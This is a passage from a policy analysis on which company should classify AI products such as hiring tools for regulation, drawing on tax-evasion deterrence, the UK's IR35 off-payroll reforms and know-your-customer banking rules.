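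Calabresi's principle can identify which company could classify a system at the lowest cost, but the law still has to give that company a reason to classify correctly. In accident law, the party that the court chooses pays for the harm, so it has a reason to take the cheap precaution. A company that classifies a hiring tool doesn't automatically have to compensate applicants who lose interviews.

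### What happens when someone else reports too

*Income Tax Evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) applies deterrence theory to tax. In its model, a taxpayer pays the normal rate on declared income and a higher penalty rate on any undeclared income the authority discovers. It pays to declare everything only if the probability of detection times the penalty rate is at least the tax rate. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, the chance of detection must be at least 50%.

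Tax authorities audit far fewer than half of all taxpayers, yet most people declare most of their income. One explanation is that people are more honest than the model assumes. Another is that they can be caught without an audit, because employers and banks also report what they pay, and a computer can compare those reports with the tax return.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, examined these explanations with an experiment in Denmark. The tax authority selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The researchers could therefore measure how much people had evaded, and whether an audit or the threat of one changed what they reported afterwards.

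People in Denmark evaded less than 1% of the tax on income that a third party had also reported, but around 40% on income that only they reported. Total evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the rest. This fits the deterrence model, because a threat matters only to people who could otherwise get away with evasion. It also suggests that many people who look honest are unable to cheat.

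The experiment is stronger evidence about audits than about third-party reporting, because the researchers randomised the audits and letters but not which kinds of income third parties reported. People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways, and their accounts are harder to get right.

US figures show a similar pattern. The table gives the share of income that people misreport, after subtracting overstatements from understatements. The figures come from *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) by the IRS, the US tax authority.

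| Type of income | What the tax authority receives | Share misreported | Projected tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | The employer's report, and tax deducted from pay | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and similar income | The payer's report | 6% | $22 billion |
| Income from sole traders, farms, rents and similar sources | Little or no outside report | 55% | $179 billion |

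These are still the latest figures. The IRS had planned to publish figures for 2023 in the autumn of 2025 but delayed them, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. They had still not appeared on 17 November 2026, when EconoTimes covered the delay in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The misreporting rates come from tax returns for 2014 to 2016, so they are older than the date suggests. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the projections for the largest parts of the gap assume people's behaviour has not changed since then.

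The 55% rate is also less certain than it looks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the estimates for 2014 to 2016 in *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS assumes that its auditors miss some income and uses a statistical method to estimate how much the best possible auditor would have found. This adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost through individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole traders, who run a business without forming a company, it raised the figure from $34 billion to $80 billion. IRS officials told the GAO that they did not know whether the method's results were too high or too low.

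Even without the adjustment, misreporting among sole traders was common. Auditors found that about 65% of them had under-reported their business income, by an average of roughly $13,500, while 28% had reported it correctly and 7.5% had over-reported it. Some of the misreporting was innocent error, which the IRS doesn't have the data to separate from fraud. But innocent errors alone would not easily explain why so many more sole traders reported too little than too much.

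If the IRS's adjustment is roughly right, its auditors miss nearly half of the under-reported income on the returns they examine. Authorities inspecting AI products could miss wrong labels in the same way. The probability of catching a wrong label is the chance that an authority inspects the product multiplied by the chance that it then recognises the error. An authority that inspected 10% of hiring tools and recognised half of the wrong labels among them would catch 5% of all wrong labels, which is the weak enforcement case in the first table.

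### When both companies want the same wrong answer

The deployer often has no reason to contradict the integrator. This limits the usefulness of the easy solution that the tax evidence seems to suggest, in which both report what a tool does and the authority compares their answers.

An employer usually has good reason to report wages correctly. It can normally deduct them from its taxable profit, so if it underreports them to help an employee, it pays more tax itself. But the employer and the worker may both save tax by treating the worker as an independent contractor rather than an employee, which is the problem that the UK's off-payroll rules address.

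The relationship between integrators and deployers is more like the second situation than the first. If a ranking tool is classified as low-risk, both companies avoid their high-risk duties, and the deployer probably pays a lower price. Because both benefit from saying that the tool "only prepares information for recruiters", they may well agree to describe it that way.

Suppose we extend the model so that an authority would catch 5% of wrong labels by itself, and the deployer independently contradicts half of the rest. The chance of detection rises to 52.5%. With the same costs as before, an integrator that bears the full cost of the duties has a threshold of about 0.38, so it labels many doubtful tools "high". If the deployer contradicts only 5% of the rest, the chance of detection is just under 10%. The threshold is then about 2, and the integrator still always labels tools "low".

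Fining both companies doesn't necessarily make them classify honestly either. They can share the savings through the price of the tool, so they may act like a single company that bears the whole cost. If each faced a €1 million penalty and the authority caught 5% of wrong labels, their combined expected loss would be €100,000, while a "low" label would still save them €200,000.

The two companies' interests differ in some ways, however. An employer that expects a discrimination claim may want proper documentation and testing. Large companies also find it harder to keep a false answer secret, because more employees know about it and could report it. An integrator's agreement with a large, cautious employer is therefore better evidence than its agreement with a small firm that wants the cheapest tool.

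A second report on an AI tool also differs from a second report on wages because classification requires judgment. An authority can check whether an employer's wage figure matches the employee's. But two honest companies could disagree about whether a CV summary is "preparatory", so the authority would learn little from their disagreement. It would learn more by comparing their answers to factual questions, such as whether the tool scores each applicant and whether recruiters see the score before they choose whom to interview.

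The most useful reports would come from someone harmed by the false label. Rejected applicants are harmed, but they rarely see how the tool works. An outside auditor could see it, but may hesitate to contradict the company that pays its fee. A competitor that has labelled its own ranking tool "high" has a motive, because the integrator is undercutting its price, and some evidence, because anyone can read the integrator's brochure.

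## What happened when the UK moved a tax classification from contractor to client?

The UK has twice changed who decides whether a contractor must pay tax like an employee. Under the off-payroll rules, often called IR35, the contractor's company made this decision from 2000. Public bodies began deciding for their contractors in 2017, and medium and large private organisations did in 2021. The legal test stayed the same, so the results give some idea of how much the decision depends on who applies it.

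### What the two labels cost

A software developer might work for a government department, the client, through a personal service company, which is a small company the developer owns. The department pays the company, often through a recruitment agency, and the developer draws the money out as a small salary and dividends. If the developer would have been an employee had the department hired them directly, the contract is "inside" the rules and the income is taxed roughly like a salary. Otherwise the contract is "outside", and the developer pays the lower taxes on company profits and dividends.

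*Investigation into the implementation of IR35 tax reforms* (2022), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives an example of a client with £50,000 to spend, using 2020/21 tax rates.

| Arrangement | Tax and National Insurance | What the worker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | £15,758 | £34,242 |
| Self-employed, hired directly | £11,304 | £38,696 |
| Self-employed, through their own company | £9,853 | £40,147 |

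An inside contractor ends up close to the first row, so the inside label costs the contractor about £5,900 on this contract. The worker bears the whole loss in this example because the client's budget is fixed. In practice, a contractor with scarce skills can ask for a higher fee, which moves some of the loss to the client. For an inside contract, the client or an agency must also run a payroll, deduct the worker's tax and pay the employer's share of National Insurance, the UK's social security contribution. The contractor may pay an employee's taxes without gaining rights such as sick pay, because tax law and employment law use separate tests.

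No statute gives a single definition of employment for this purpose. Whoever decides must weigh several factors, including whether the worker may send a substitute, how far the client controls the work and whether the worker could lose money on the contract. Even HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, can defend a wrong classification for years. *HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends* (Young, 2026) reports that HMRC will not appeal a ruling that football referees are self-employed.

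### When the contractor's company decided

From 2000 to 2017, the company that sold the developer's work also decided how to tax the income. In May 2016 HMRC estimated that only 10% of the companies that should have applied the rules to at least part of their income were doing so. It put the lost tax at £440 million for 2016–17.

The 10% figure covers only companies with some inside work, so it doesn't mean that 90% of all contractors underpaid. HMRC produced the estimate in the month it began consulting on taking the decision away from public-sector contractors. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most of these companies would still have been giving the wrong answer.

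The threshold model would predict much the same. A contractor's company gained from declaring a contract "outside" the rules and was unlikely to be checked. HMRC had to examine each company and contract separately, and concluded it could never do this well enough to secure compliance overall. By one estimate, there were about 307,000 such companies in 2015, and the number was growing by more than 5% a year. Clients had little reason to object because they avoided employer's National Insurance, and the National Audit Office says they often encouraged workers to set up companies.

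The government tried smaller changes first. After a review in 2012, for example, it required public bodies to put their most senior staff on the payroll except in exceptional circumstances. HMRC still found widespread non-compliance.

### When public bodies took over

In April 2017 the government made public bodies responsible for classifying the contractors they used, and for the unpaid tax if they failed to apply the rules properly. HMRC could then examine how one department made its decisions instead of pursuing each contractor's company.

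HMRC estimates that within two years, public-sector payrolls included at least 50,000 more people who had previously worked through their own companies and paid less tax. It collected an extra £550 million in income tax and National Insurance in the first year. The net gain was £250 million, against a forecast of £150 million, because many of these people would otherwise have paid other taxes through their companies. Some of the increase may have had other causes, such as the health service's existing efforts to save money by relying less on agency staff.

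Public bodies also made expensive mistakes. In their 2020–21 accounts, government departments and agencies recorded £263 million that they had paid, owed or expected to owe for applying the rules wrongly, including £87.9 million at the Department for Work and Pensions.

This total is larger than the tax the government lost through the mistakes, because HMRC could not at the time subtract what the contractors and their companies had already paid. It also assumed that every worker had used up their tax-free allowance on other income. The Public Accounts Committee's *Lessons from implementing IR35 reforms* (2022), a report by members of Parliament, criticised HMRC for taxing the same income twice. If a contractor then claimed back their own tax, the department could end up paying all of it. HMRC can now set off tax that the worker or their company has already paid, and its manual page *ESM10039*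 explains how they can appeal against this.

The £263 million also depends on HMRC's view of the law. No public body had challenged a decision in court by the time the National Audit Office reported, and HMRC told the auditors that one government department was very unlikely to sue another.

### How well-placed clients got it wrong

The most common mistake concerned substitutes. HMRC had published a free online questionnaire, Check Employment Status for Tax (CEST), one month before the 2017 rules began. One question was whether the client would ever reject a substitute with the same skills and security clearance. A hiring manager who would always accept such a person answered no. If the worker also had to pay the substitute, CEST returned "self-employed". But many contracts gave the department a right to reject any substitute, which made yes the correct answer even if nobody ever used the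 right.

HMRC found this error in every case that had reached an advanced stage by September 2021. In some departments, it had given most contractors the wrong tax status. Departments had the contracts and their managers knew the work, but the departments had not made sure the managers knew what the contracts said. An organisation can therefore have all the facts it needs and still give a wrong answer, because the person filling in the form knows only some of them.

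HMRC estimates that CEST also returned "unable to determine" in 15% of cases between March 2017 and October 2019, and in 20% after an update that November. It also classed fewer people as employed after the update. HMRC designed CEST to give no answer in marginal cases, so the increase in undecided cases doesn't mean that it had become less accurate. A client that got no answer had to ring a helpline, hire an adviser or decide for itself.

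Large, well-funded bodies did not always make good decisions. By September 2021, HMRC had started to review 15 government departments and 15 local authorities. It dropped the reviews of only two departments, but ten local authorities, because the risk looked low. HMRC suggested to the Public Accounts Committee that smaller bodies may do better when the people responsible for compliance are closer to those who do the hiring. However, HMRC had concentrated on central government, and a dropped review doesn't prove that a local authority's decisions were right.

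Departments also had a reason to prefer "outside", because until 2021 a contractor who disliked a department's decision could move to a private client and go back to deciding their own status. In HMRC's 2018 research, 32% of bodies that ran payroll for several organisations and 22% of those that ran only their own said contractor posts had become harder to fill.

Public bodies still face tax bills for past IR35 decisions. HMRC began checking the Cabinet Office's decisions in 2019 and concluded only in October 2025 that the department had not taken reasonable care. The department had stated in its accounts for five years running that it applied the rules with care. *Cabinet Office sets aside £38.5m for IR35 bill after HMRC ruling* (Ingham, 2026) reports a possible further penalty of up to £8.9 million. In November 2026, *Home Office Sets Aside £80.7m For IR35 failings* (The Global Recruiter,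 2026) reported a provision for possible past breaches. In December, *NHS England Face IR35 Liability “in the Tens of Millions”* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reported past non-compliance affecting up to 4,500 people.

These cases mostly concern old decisions, so they are poor evidence of how often public bodies make mistakes today, though better evidence of how long a mistake can last. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, took six years to reach a conclusion about one government department, even though the department was cooperating.

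### The rules since 2021

In April 2021, after a year's delay because of the pandemic, the government extended the client's duty to medium and large organisations in the private and voluntary sectors. It also changed the procedure for everyone.

1. The client decides the worker's status and issues a status determination statement. According to HMRC's *ESM10013*, the statement is valid only if it says whether the worker would be an employee for tax purposes, gives reasons, and results from reasonable care.
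2. The client gives the statement to the worker and to the organisation it contracts with, usually an agency. Until it does so, the client itself must deduct and pay any tax due.
3. The agency that receives an "inside" statement becomes the "deemed employer", which means that it must deduct the worker's tax and pay the employer's contributions. If there is another agency below it, it passes on the statement, and the duty moves down with it. If there is no agency, the client is the deemed employer.
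4. The worker or the deemed employer can object. The client then has 45 calendar days to confirm its decision with reasons or to change it.

Each deadline and handover has a financial consequence. HMRC's *ESM10011* describes the client's liability as an incentive to pass on the statement. A client that misses the 45-day deadline for replying to a disagreement becomes the deemed employer until it replies, according to *Client-led disagreement process (part 10)*. If HMRC can't collect the tax from a company lower down the chain, it may recover it from the first agency, so *Off-payroll working rules for agencies* tells that agency to consider carefully whom it contracts with.

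The disagreement process is weak because the client rules on objections to its own decision. The Public Accounts Committee pointed out in 2022 that workers have no independent body to appeal to. Workers who disagree can only file a tax return on the basis they think correct and ask HMRC for a refund.

Small private clients are exempt, so the contractor's company still decides the tax classification, as in 2000. Under the original limits in HMRC's *ESM10006*, a company counts as medium or large if it exceeds two of three thresholds for two years in a row: £10.2 million in turnover, £5.1 million in assets and 50 employees. Public bodies are not exempt, whatever their size.

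### What reasonable care protects against

HMRC's *ESM10014* defines reasonable care as acting as "a prudent and reasonable person in the client's position" would. HMRC expects more from a multinational with its own finance department than from a much smaller firm. A careful client might train the people who decide, involve someone who understands the work, answer CEST accurately, keep records and review the decision when the job changes. The client can pay an outside firm to make the decisions, but it remains responsible for checking them.

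Suppose a bank hires a developer through an agency. The bank does all of this, concludes that the contract is outside IR35, and issues its statement. HMRC later shows that the contract was inside. The bank doesn't owe the tax merely because it was wrong. Someone further down the chain owes it, normally the agency, which had no part in the decision.

This protection applies only if the client is not already the deemed employer, and a client that hires the developer's company directly always is. HMRC's *Short-term impact of the Off-Payroll Working Rules Reform* (2022), a survey of 353 medium and large organisations, found that clients engaged about three quarters of contractor companies directly. In most cases, then, a careful client that wrongly says "outside" still owes the tax. Its care can help it avoid a penalty, because the size of a penalty depends on whether the error was careless or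 deliberate.

The care test is also meant to stop clients from declaring every contractor inside to protect themselves. In HMRC's example, a medium-sized company does this without looking at the contractors' different terms. HMRC says the company has failed to take reasonable care and remains responsible for the tax. A client may give the same answer to a group of workers only if they have the same terms and work in the same way.

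But the penalty for excessive caution looks weak. The company in HMRC's example becomes responsible for tax "if due", and no employment tax is due for a worker who was really outside. That worker should get a refund of any deductions. The company might have some trouble correcting the payroll, but it would pay far less for wrongly classifying a worker as "inside" than as "outside".

### Did larger private clients avoid the question?

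HMRC's *Update to the impacts of the 2021 off-payroll working rules reform* (2025) estimates that the private-sector reform affected about 120,000 workers and raised £4.2 billion by the end of March 2023. The average tax increase was £10,000 a year for each affected worker, including the employer's taxes. HMRC also estimates that contractors formed about 45,000 fewer new companies than expected from past trends. It warns that it can't fully separate the reform's effects from the pandemic's, and that there is no legal definition of which companies to count.

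Surprisingly few contractors kept working through their own companies while being taxed as employees, an arrangement known as deemed employment. Between October 2019 and March 2022, about 280,000 people moved from their own company's payroll to someone else's. Of these, 96% became employees of another organisation, and clients or agencies reported 4% as deemed employees.

This does not measure how clients reacted to the reform, because HMRC thinks the reform caused only about 40% of the 280,000 to move. The rest would have changed jobs or arrangements anyway. But the conclusion still holds for the 120,000 whom the reform affected. HMRC counted roughly 10,000 deemed employees, and even if all of them belong to that group, they make up only about 8% of it.

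One explanation is that clients avoided the classification by changing how they hired. A company that hires only people on a payroll doesn't have to determine anyone's status, issue a statement or answer objections. Some firms in HMRC's survey said they preferred employees or agency staff because this reduced their paperwork and risk. Among organisations that used fewer contractor companies in September 2021 than in March 2020, 80% of those that handled contractors for a single establishment said the reform was at least part of the reason, as did 23 of the 26 that handled them for a group.

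Another explanation is that clients did classify the contracts, and the contractors then stopped working through their own companies. Once a contract is inside the rules, a personal service company saves little tax and still needs accounts and an accountant. A developer in that position might reasonably ask for a permanent job. Firms in the survey also described this, and HMRC's figures can't show how many people followed each path.

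Whether a client decides that a contractor is "inside" the rules or stops using contractor companies makes little difference to the tax authority, because a payroll produces the tax either way. The difference matters more to a contractor who really was independent. A client that stops using contractor companies has not misclassified anyone, and the Public Accounts Committee accepted that clients may lawfully stop. The contractor has no statement to dispute. A refusal to hire therefore leaves less of a record than a wrong "inside" decision, although the contractor may lose more.

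Most clients did not go that far. HMRC estimates that work through personal service companies may have fallen by as little as 14% between September 2019 and April 2022. In its 2022 survey, 45% of group-level organisations and 34% of single establishments said all their contractor companies were outside the rules.

### Did clients put too many people inside?

Advisers and contractors had warned that clients would choose "inside" out of fear. The National Audit Office looked for this in the public sector and found no clear evidence of how often it happened. Evidence from the private sector is conflicting.

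| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Contractors, in a survey by a compliance firm | Nearly half said their last client at first banned contractor companies |
| Contractors, in a survey by their association | 21% said their current client had declared everyone inside |
| Clients handling contractors for a group, in HMRC's survey | 4% decided without a formal assessment |
| Clients handling them for one establishment, in HMRC's survey | 9% decided without a formal assessment |

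Both sides had reasons to slant their answers. The contractors' association was campaigning against the reform's effects, and contractors who felt badly treated were probably more likely to reply. HMRC had commissioned the survey of clients and does not accept blanket decisions as reasonable care, so clients had a reason not to admit to making them.

The figures could also all be roughly right, because HMRC's survey counted organisations and the other two counted contractors. If a few large banks, each with thousands of contractors, issued blanket decisions, many contractors would report one even though hardly any organisations had issued them.

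Dispute figures don't show how often clients classified contractors correctly. Only 12% of group-level organisations and 15% of single establishments in HMRC's survey had faced a dispute, but a contractor who needs the next contract may not complain. Disputes also often ended with the contractor joining a payroll, which doesn't show who was right. HMRC told the Public Accounts Committee that about 500 workers had contacted it because they thought a client had treated them incorrectly. The committee criticised HMRC for not doing its own research with contractors.

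More recent reports don't fill the gap. The Global Recruiter's *Contractors say IR35 has cost them £44,000* (2026) covers people who say that clients wrongly placed them inside the rules, but nobody independently checked their status. Ingham (2026) reports in *Foreign Office puts 438 of 500 contractor roles inside IR35 after review* that the department now has 438 of 500 contractor roles inside the rules. That could mean that its earlier decisions were badly wrong, or that it faces a large tax bill and has become too cautious.

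Some over-classification probably occurred, because a wrong "outside" decision can cost a client a lot and a wrong "inside" decision very little. Nobody has measured it by having an expert redo a random sample of "inside" decisions.

### Changes in 2026 and 2027

The government is now returning some of these decisions to contractors, mostly as a side effect of a change to company law. In April 2025 it raised two of the thresholds that define a small company, to £15 million in turnover and £7.5 million in assets. The off-payroll rules use the same definition, so more clients will become exempt.

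Early notices said the exemption could widen from April 2026, but HMRC later corrected the date, as Moore describes in *No OPW-free future for 14,000 firms until 2027/28, ‘earliest’ says HMRC*. According to HMRC's *ESM10006A*, a company must first complete a financial year under the new limits and reach the filing deadline for its accounts, so the exemption can't widen before the 2027/28 tax year. Moore puts the number of newly small firms at up to 14,000. Computer Weekly's *HMRC predicts IR35-related £20m annual tax loss* cites government figures of 10,000 firms and 20,000 contractors.

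HMRC expects that, after the change, some contractors will classify themselves less strictly than their clients did. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will change their arrangements and return to non-compliance, according to a freedom of information response obtained by Computer Weekly. Each would pay about £10,000 less tax a year, at a total cost of around £20 million. The law on who counts as an employee will stay the same, and the contractors may have the same workplace and manager as before.

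Dave Chaplin, who runs the compliance firm IR35 Shield, disagrees and expects no change in the tax paid, because contractors will still have to follow the original legislation. He is right about the law, but the same legislation applied from 2000 to 2017, when HMRC found widespread non-compliance. Both views are forecasts, and it will be some years before tax returns show who was right.

A separate reform of umbrella companies, which employ contractors and supply them to clients, took effect on 6 April 2026. A worker on an umbrella company's payroll is already an employee, so the client has no off-payroll status to decide. Around the time of the 2021 reform, about 54,000 people moved from their own company's payroll to an umbrella company's, and HMRC thinks many did so because of that reform.

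The 2021 reform gave clients a reason to move workers to umbrella companies, because those workers did not have to be classified. Some umbrella companies then failed to pay the tax. Five years later, the government had to introduce rules that let HMRC recover it from the agency that contracts with the client, or from the client if there is no agency, even where the umbrella company is at fault. Pinsent Masons' *UK employers review umbrella supply chains as PAYE risk shifts* describes employers checking their supply chains and rewriting contracts in response.

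### How the chain compares with M, I and D

The contractor's company most closely resembles the integrator. Both are sellers that gain from the lighter classification, often along with their customers. The client resembles the deployer. On this reading, the UK started with something like the AI Act's arrangement and then moved the job of classifying from the seller to the buyer.

| Off-payroll rules | CV example | Main difference |
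|---|---|---|
| Contractor's company | I, the integrator | I classifies one product for many customers |
| Agency | A reseller, if there is one | A reseller can't carry out I's design duties in the way an agency can deduct tax |
| Client | D, the deployer | D can't see inside the product |
| No equivalent | M, the foundation model provider | Nobody in the tax chain supplies a general input with thousands of possible uses |
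| HMRC | Market surveillance authority | HMRC already receives data on pay and companies |

We can therefore learn almost nothing from the UK's experience about whether the model provider should decide. It is more useful for choosing between the integrator and the deployer, but that comparison also fails in several ways.

Moving the tax decision to clients reduced the number of parties that HMRC had to watch, because one department might use thousands of contractors, each with a separate company. For AI products the ratio is reversed, with one integrator supplying many deployers. If integrator I sells its ranking tool to 500 employers, the authority can check one classification by I, but it would have to check 500 if D and the other customers each made their own. HMRC's main reason for the reform would then be a reason to leave the decision with the integrator.

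A department can also watch how a developer works, who gives the instructions and whether anyone has ever sent a substitute. These facts largely determine the developer's status, although the Public Accounts Committee noted that courts may also look at the contractor's other work, which the client can't see. By contrast, an AI tool's class depends first on the purpose that I states, so D is better placed to judge it only when D uses the tool for a different purpose.

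Late correction works much better for tax than for hiring. HMRC could reach a conclusion in 2025 about contracts that began in 2017, and collect the tax with interest. An authority that reclassified I's tool after eight years could fine I, but it could not give the rejected applicants the interviews they missed. D also couldn't fix the problem by paying more if the missing work was I's responsibility.

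The two errors also harm different people. When a client wrongly classifies a contractor as "outside", the Treasury loses money, and HMRC has a motive to find the error and a good deal of data to help. When the client wrongly chooses "inside", the contractor can see the effect on their payslip. A rejected applicant sees nothing comparable, so a right to object within 45 days would help only if someone first told the applicant there was a decision to object to.

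The UK changed more than who decides a contractor's tax classification. It also made the client liable for unpaid tax, gave HMRC larger organisations to inspect and, in 2021, began requiring a written statement with reasons. The extra revenue came from all these changes together, and nobody tested them separately. If an AI law made the deployer classify the tool but left the integrator to pay for every mistake, the deployer would have little reason to take the care that the UK rules require of a client, and the British figures would be a poor guide to the result.

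## What do know-your-customer rules show about making the supplier decide?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have required banks to judge their customers for decades. A bank resembles a foundation model provider in some ways, unlike anyone in the UK's tax chain. It sells a general service to many customers, earns little from most of them and doesn't control what they do with it. Governments still expect it to notice when a customer launders money, which usually means hiding that the money came from crime.

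### How a bank classifies a customer

The international standard is *The FATF Recommendations* (2012), which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, last amended in June 2026. Recommendation 10 covers checks on customers. Countries write the standard into their own laws, so details vary, but the procedure is much the same everywhere. Suppose a company that imports used cars wants to open an account.

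1. The bank identifies the company and confirms its details from an independent source, such as a company register.
2. It finds the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company. If a holding company abroad owns the importer, the bank has to find out who is behind the holding company.
3. It establishes what the account is for. The importer might say that it will pay suppliers in Japan and receive about $200,000 a month from car dealers.
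4. It rates the risk, taking account of the countries involved, the type of business, the owners and how much cash the company handles.
5. It adjusts its checks to the rating. It might ask a high-risk customer to prove where its money comes from and require a senior manager to approve the account. A low-risk customer gets simpler checks.
6. It monitors the account. A payment of $3 million from a jewellery company would not fit what the importer said in step 3.
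7. If it suspects a crime, it reports the customer to a government agency, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It must not tell the customer about the report.

If the bank can't complete the first three steps, it should refuse the account.

A bank only has to report activity that looks suspicious. The state then investigates, so the bank never has to decide whether its customer is a criminal. An integrator that classifies a hiring tool under the AI Act has a harder job, because its classification determines which legal duties apply until an authority overrules it.

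### When another firm has already checked

Under Recommendation 17, a country may let a bank rely on another firm for the first three steps, such as a foreign bank that already knows the importer, but the bank must still monitor the account. It must obtain the information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents on request. It must also satisfy itself that the other firm is legally required to carry out such checks and is supervised.

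The bank that opened the account also stays responsible for the checks, so the authorities can blame it if the foreign bank overlooked one of the importer's owners.

An AI law could copy this arrangement. M would accept I's classification of its hiring tool but would answer to the authority if that classification was wrong. This would give M a reason to choose careful integrators and ask them for evidence. Recommendation 17 also suggests that M should rely on I's classification only if the law holds I to some standard too, because a company with nothing to lose from a wrong answer can't offer much assurance.

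### What a bank loses from each mistake

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Customers also became more evasive, and some split their deposits to stay below $10,000, the amount above which banks have to report cash transactions.

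Penalties later grew much larger. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) reports that failures to report suspicious activity cost Riggs Bank $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million in the early 2000s. The authorities fined banks for missing suspicious transactions, but not for reporting innocent people. One such report named Bob Dole, a former US Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

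Refusing a customer costs a bank less than investigating one. Suppose an account for a small money-transfer business earns the bank $2,000 a year. The bank thinks there is a 1% chance each year that someone will launder money through it, and a 10% chance that the authorities would then find out and impose a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000 a year, so the bank closes the account, although the business is almost certainly honest. Even if stricter checks cut the risk by four fifths, the expected fine would still be $2,000, as much as the account earns, and the bank would lose whatever it spent on the checks.

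These figures are invented. The bank would reach the same result for every business of this type, so it may drop them all without examining each one. Bankers call this de-risking. A business that can't find another bank may have to close, and the bank bears none of that loss. In the threshold model, this means the bank bears only a small share of the cost of saying "high".

KYC rules also shift most of the cost of enforcement onto suppliers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million. The larger figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and FinCEN is not the only agency involved, but neither fact explains such a large difference.

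### How high fines can make reports useless

Takáts developed a formal model of this problem, named after the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. The government sees only whether the bank reported it, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

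Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank will find 90 of the 100 criminal transfers suspicious, but also 90 of the 900 legal ones, so half the transfers it finds suspicious will be legal.

| What the bank reports | Number of reports | Laundering among them | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only transfers that look suspicious | 180 | 90 | 50% |
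| Every transfer | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

In the second row, the bank has missed no criminal transfers, so no one can fine it. But investigators still know only what they knew before, that one transfer in ten was criminal.

The size of the fine determines which row the bank chooses. Takáts uses these quantities:

- α is the share of transfers that are money laundering.
- δ is the probability that the bank's signal is right.
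- m is the cost of monitoring a transfer, and c is the cost of filing a report.
- I₀ is the probability that the government discovers the truth about a transfer the bank did not report.
- F is the fine.

To make the bank monitor at all, the fine F must be at least [(1 − α − δ + 2αδ)c + m] / (αδI₀). The numerator is what the bank spends per transfer if it monitors and reports only the suspicious ones. The denominator is the probability that doing so saves it from a fine.

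The fine must also be low enough that the bank doesn't report transfers it considers harmless. This requires F to be at most (α + δ − 2αδ)c / [α(1 − δ)I₀]. Above this limit, even the small chance that a harmless-looking transfer is criminal makes reporting it cheaper than risking the fine.

If monitoring costs $10, a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 2% of unreported laundering, the fine has to be between about $15,600 and $410,000. A smaller fine may leave the bank with no reason to monitor, and a larger one makes it report everything. In the model, reporting everything leads to no more prosecutions than reporting nothing.

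Takáts concludes from this that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder, and the bank responds to the fine and the chance of detection together. If the government uncovered 4% of unreported laundering instead of 2%, the upper limit would fall to $205,000. A $300,000 fine, which produces useful reports at the 2% rate, would then produce useless ones.

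A fee for each report can help by making false alarms cost the bank money. A $100 fee would double the cost of a report and raise the original upper limit to $820,000. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, so that banks keep the incentive without paying more on average.

The result depends on the assumption that a bank can't put everything it knows into a short report. If the bank could convey how strong its suspicion was, investigators could ignore the weakest reports. This matters for AI because a bare "high-risk" label contains very little information. If a nervous model provider labelled 1,000 customers high-risk, an authority would not know which to inspect. It could sort them if each entry stated what the product does and to whom.

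### Evidence on defensive reporting

US data from the years around 2000 fit the model. The fines FinCEN imposed for failures to report suspicious activity grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and had not recovered by 2003. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were filing more reports to protect themselves, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

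This evidence is only suggestive. The attacks of September 2001 changed what prosecutors worked on as well as what banks reported. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant. FinCEN's warning is better evidence of the motive, since FinCEN was the agency that had to read the reports.

Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential inspection data to compare changes in banks' reporting after an inspection with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority took further action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, as it would have been if the banks were only protecting themselves.

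The two findings can both be right. In Takáts's model, more pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit, and the fines Italian banks faced may have been below it. An inspection can also show a bank how to report better, which a fine doesn't. For AI rules, this is a reason to give authorities enough staff to inspect suppliers' procedures instead of relying on very large fines.

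According to *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), the United States and Europe moved from fixed rules to a risk-based approach because of excessive and useless reporting. Under a fixed rule, a bank reports every cash deposit above some amount. Under a risk-based one, it uses its own judgment, which lets a sensible bank be more selective but also lets a frightened one report more out of caution.

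### Customers who lose their accounts

Closed accounts are harder to study than defensive reports. Every report reaches an agency that can count it, whereas a bank can generally turn away an unprofitable customer without telling any authority why. The customer may not learn the reason either, because the bank has to keep any suspicion report secret.

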